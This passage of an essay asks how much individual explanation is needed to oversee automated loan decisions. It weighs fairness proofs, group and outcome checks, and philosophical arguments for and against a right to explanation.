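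*FairZK* (2025) describes a way to prove a fairness score for a secret model, using summary information about the people it will assess. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tested proofs on real American mortgage applications from 2022. They divided 32,768 applications into 32 batches and proved the approval gap between groups for each batch in under four seconds. The combined figure was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap. They also proved how well the model was calibrated, which took about 15 seconds per batch.

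The system is still far from what a bank supervisor would need. Uddin and colleagues list nine requirements based on American guidance for banks and have built proofs for two. The software can't yet handle gradient-boosted trees, which lenders often use. An extreme placeholder value in the mortgage data also distorted the approval gap until the researchers found and removed it. A proof guarantees the calculation but does not check whether the data make sense, so the resulting figure can still be misleading.

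| Would the check reveal the problem? | False record | Bias against foreign nationals | Applicant unlike the training data | Rule about parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh decision | Yes, with source documents | No | Often | No, though the clerk may not apply the rule |
| Group comparison | No | Yes | Rarely | Only if someone looks for it |
| Later outcomes | No | Yes, after a year or more | Rarely | No |
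| Proof of one fixed rule | No | Only with proofs about groups | No | No |

Together, the checks can deal with the first three refusals reasonably well without anyone explaining an individual score. But a count of errors would not reveal the rule that penalises people for their parents' debts, so someone has to learn that the model applies it and then judge whether it is acceptable. Oversight therefore requires knowing why the system decided as it did when the problem is an unjust rule, but mostly does not when the problem is a factual or statistical mistake.

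### Challenging a decision

Another argument for explanations is that applicants need them to use their right to contest a decision, because they cannot challenge what they do not understand. The Court of Justice accepted a version of this argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The argument also matters for oversight, since complaints direct reviewers to cases that are more likely to be wrong.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that American proposals focus largely on governing whole systems in advance. They argue that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the principle that the state must follow fair procedures before it takes something from a person. The legal scholar Emre Bayamlıoğlu uses the right to contest in Article 22 to determine how much transparency a controller owes. On this approach, what a bank must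 disclose depends on what a person needs to challenge its decision.

What an applicant needs in order to challenge a decision varies. The applicant with the false record needs only a list of the data the bank used, and she can dispute the missed payment without knowing how it affected her score. The applicant from abroad needs a chance to send in evidence the bank never asked for. The applicant penalised for her parents' debts needs to know the rule the bank applied. The foreign national needs figures about other people, which an explanation of her own refusal would not contain. Some applicants can therefore challenge a decision without an explanation.

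An explanation may also not be enough to correct a wrong decision. If a bank tells an applicant that her debts are too high for her income, she still needs to see the amounts it used, and if they are wrong, someone has to run the application again with the correct ones.

#### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh gives the fullest philosophical defence of explanation in *The right to explanation*. She bases the right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to have their interests represented when an institution makes its rules, adapt their behaviour to those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Her example of someone who can do none of these is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him or how the court works.

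In her view, the interest is weighty when an institution has power over people who can't reasonably avoid it. She gives the example of schoolteachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs partly because of a complex, proprietary model of their performance and could find nobody to explain why.

A right to explanations exists only if they protect this interest better than the alternatives do, and if the burden of providing them is tolerable. Vredenburgh therefore considers whether evidence of wrongdoing, for example from an audit, would be enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that fact alone.

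Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and would not have recognised the evidence for what it was. They would need to know why the employer thought the test relevant. This is a fair point about audits that nobody acts on, but Behm's father managed without an explanation because he knew the law, so the case supports legal help at least as strongly as explanation.

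Her proposal includes such help from experts who would, free of charge, interpret decisions and speak for people, as caseworkers do in welfare offices. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call who could tell them which form was missing.

She also asks only that institutions state their main rules and the reasons for them, and tell people what generally leads to a good result, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. They need not reconstruct each decision. She cites an Australian system that sent people notices of welfare debts. It spread their yearly income evenly over every fortnight, which overstated what seasonal workers earned in months without work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their notices without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

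Under this standard, the bank would have to disclose that it counts parents' debts and say why. The applicant with the false record might not get what she needs, since she can't learn what is in her file from a general rule. But Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations where correcting mistakes is especially important, and gives loans as an example.

### Arguments against a general right

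Taylor accepts that explanations would serve good purposes, but doubts that people can have the ones they need. In her view, an explanation identifies what made a difference to a decision, at a level of detail that suits the person's aim. A loan applicant who wants to reapply may only need to know that she lacks a long loan history. If she wants to know whether the decision was fair, she must also learn why the bank counts loan history. A long history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or merely be more common among the wealthy.

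Taylor argues that complex models may not yield even the simpler kind of information, and that the bank usually keeps its reasons secret, so she would judge automated systems by their results. In her view, if a system consistently favours the rich or produces racist outcomes, that is enough reason to act, however the system works internally.

Taylor's proposal amounts to group comparisons and outcome monitoring, so it would detect the bias against foreign nationals but miss the false record. She admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect people's control over their own lives. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle than she suggests, because although a law cannot make a model easier to understand, it can require the bank to give its reasons.

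In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg argue that the usual versions of this right are unnecessary, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on science. For example, a council may refuse planning permission because of a flood model that the householder could never understand, and few people think this violates a right.

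They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. The four refusals partly support this view, since only the rule about parents clearly requires an explanation, and a general account of the model would provide it. But rarity is a weak reason to deny a right. Most convictions are presumably correct, yet every convicted person may appeal, because nobody can tell beforehand which convictions are wrong. Similarly, nobody can tell beforehand which applicants were refused without justification.

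In 2026, Cordasco and Véliz challenged the argument from self-advocacy in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. An explanation helps people defend their interests only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it). They argue that both qualities conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where nobody can state the criteria in advance and the decision-maker has to discover them. A committee choosing a research director might recognise the best candidate by qualities it had not thought to list. If it had to justify its choice by criteria anyone could check, it might have to pick someone worse.

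Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself justify a general right to detailed explanations. Institutions may still owe people such explanations for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

Lending is only partly open-ended, because the bank knows in advance that it wants borrowers who repay, although it uses a model to find which facts predict repayment. The bank can therefore measure how much accuracy it would lose by using an explainable model, and it should count the errors left at the end of the whole process. Suppose a complex model makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and an explainable one makes 530. If applicants get 60 mistakes corrected when they receive clear reasons, but only 10 when they don't, 470 errors remain under the explainable model and 490 under the complex one. If the gap between the models were large enough, or few enough applicants complained,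 the complex model would leave fewer errors.

### The standard for human decision-makers

A loan officer forty years ago could not have fully explained his judgement either. Taylor notes that a right to explanation would demand far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. She also cites Alex London's point that doctors recommend many treatments because good evidence shows they work, even though nobody can explain well why.

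Whether the law requires reasons for a decision depends on what is at stake, and often not on whether a person or a machine made it. Vredenburgh mentions that British employers must give reasons for a dismissal on request, and that American lenders must give the principal reasons for every refusal of credit. An employer who turns down a job applicant usually doesn't have to give a reason. But American discrimination law requires employers to justify a hiring practice once the statistics suggest discrimination. As a rule of thumb, regulators look for groups hired at no more than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If the same test applied to lending, the bank that approved 48% of foreign nationals and 63% of citizens would have to justify its practice, because the first rate is 76% of the second.

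There are still reasons to treat models differently from people. A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants whose files he handles, while a flaw in a model affects every applicant. A person can also respond to an argument, as Psyche points out, so an applicant can reason with an officer who has misjudged her, but not with a score. In other respects the model is easier to examine. The bank can run it again with one fact changed and see whether the result changes, whereas an officer asked how he would have treated the same woman if she were a citizen can only guess.

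So it is reasonable to demand more testing of models than of people. It is harder to justify demanding a deeper account of how a model reached each decision, because nobody could give one for a human decision.

### What individual review needs

A clerk can review a loan refusal without an explanation of the credit score if he has the source documents, understands the reasons for the lending policy, and can talk to the applicant. He can then correct a false record, and will often recognise when an applicant from abroad is a good risk. An explanation is still useful when the file contains hundreds of entries and he has time to check only a few.

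If he suspects that the model treats foreign nationals too harshly, he should report it rather than try to correct a problem he cannot see. Approving a few more foreign nationals on instinct would help those few but hide the pattern from his managers.

Even if a bank's clerk can review a refusal without an explanation, the bank must still give the applicant one. The Consumer Credit Directive entitles her to it, as does Article 15 of the GDPR if the refusal was solely automated. The explanation also helps her take part in the review.

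### What system-level oversight needs

Managers and regulators can do most of their work without explanations of individual decisions. They need figures for each group, so someone must record nationality or other sensitive facts. They also need results for some applicants whom the model would have refused, and they must be sure that the model they test is the one in use. They have to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and Kroll and colleagues warn that some systems update themselves after every decision.

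Oversight requires an account of the model itself. Someone with the power to change the model has to know which facts it uses and why the bank included them. Otherwise, a rule like the one about parents' debts will go unchallenged because it passes every statistical test. For a very complex model, the account may be only a list of inputs, with the measured effect of each and the reasons for collecting it. That is enough for people to debate whether the model should use parents' debts.

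The checks on groups and outcomes would still miss false records, but managers can estimate how common these are by having clerks compare a random sample of decisions with the source documents. If clerks check 600 of the bank's 4,000 refusals in a year and find 12 based on someone else's data, then about 80 of the 4,000 probably are. If only five applicants complained, the bank can't rely on complaints to find the rest.
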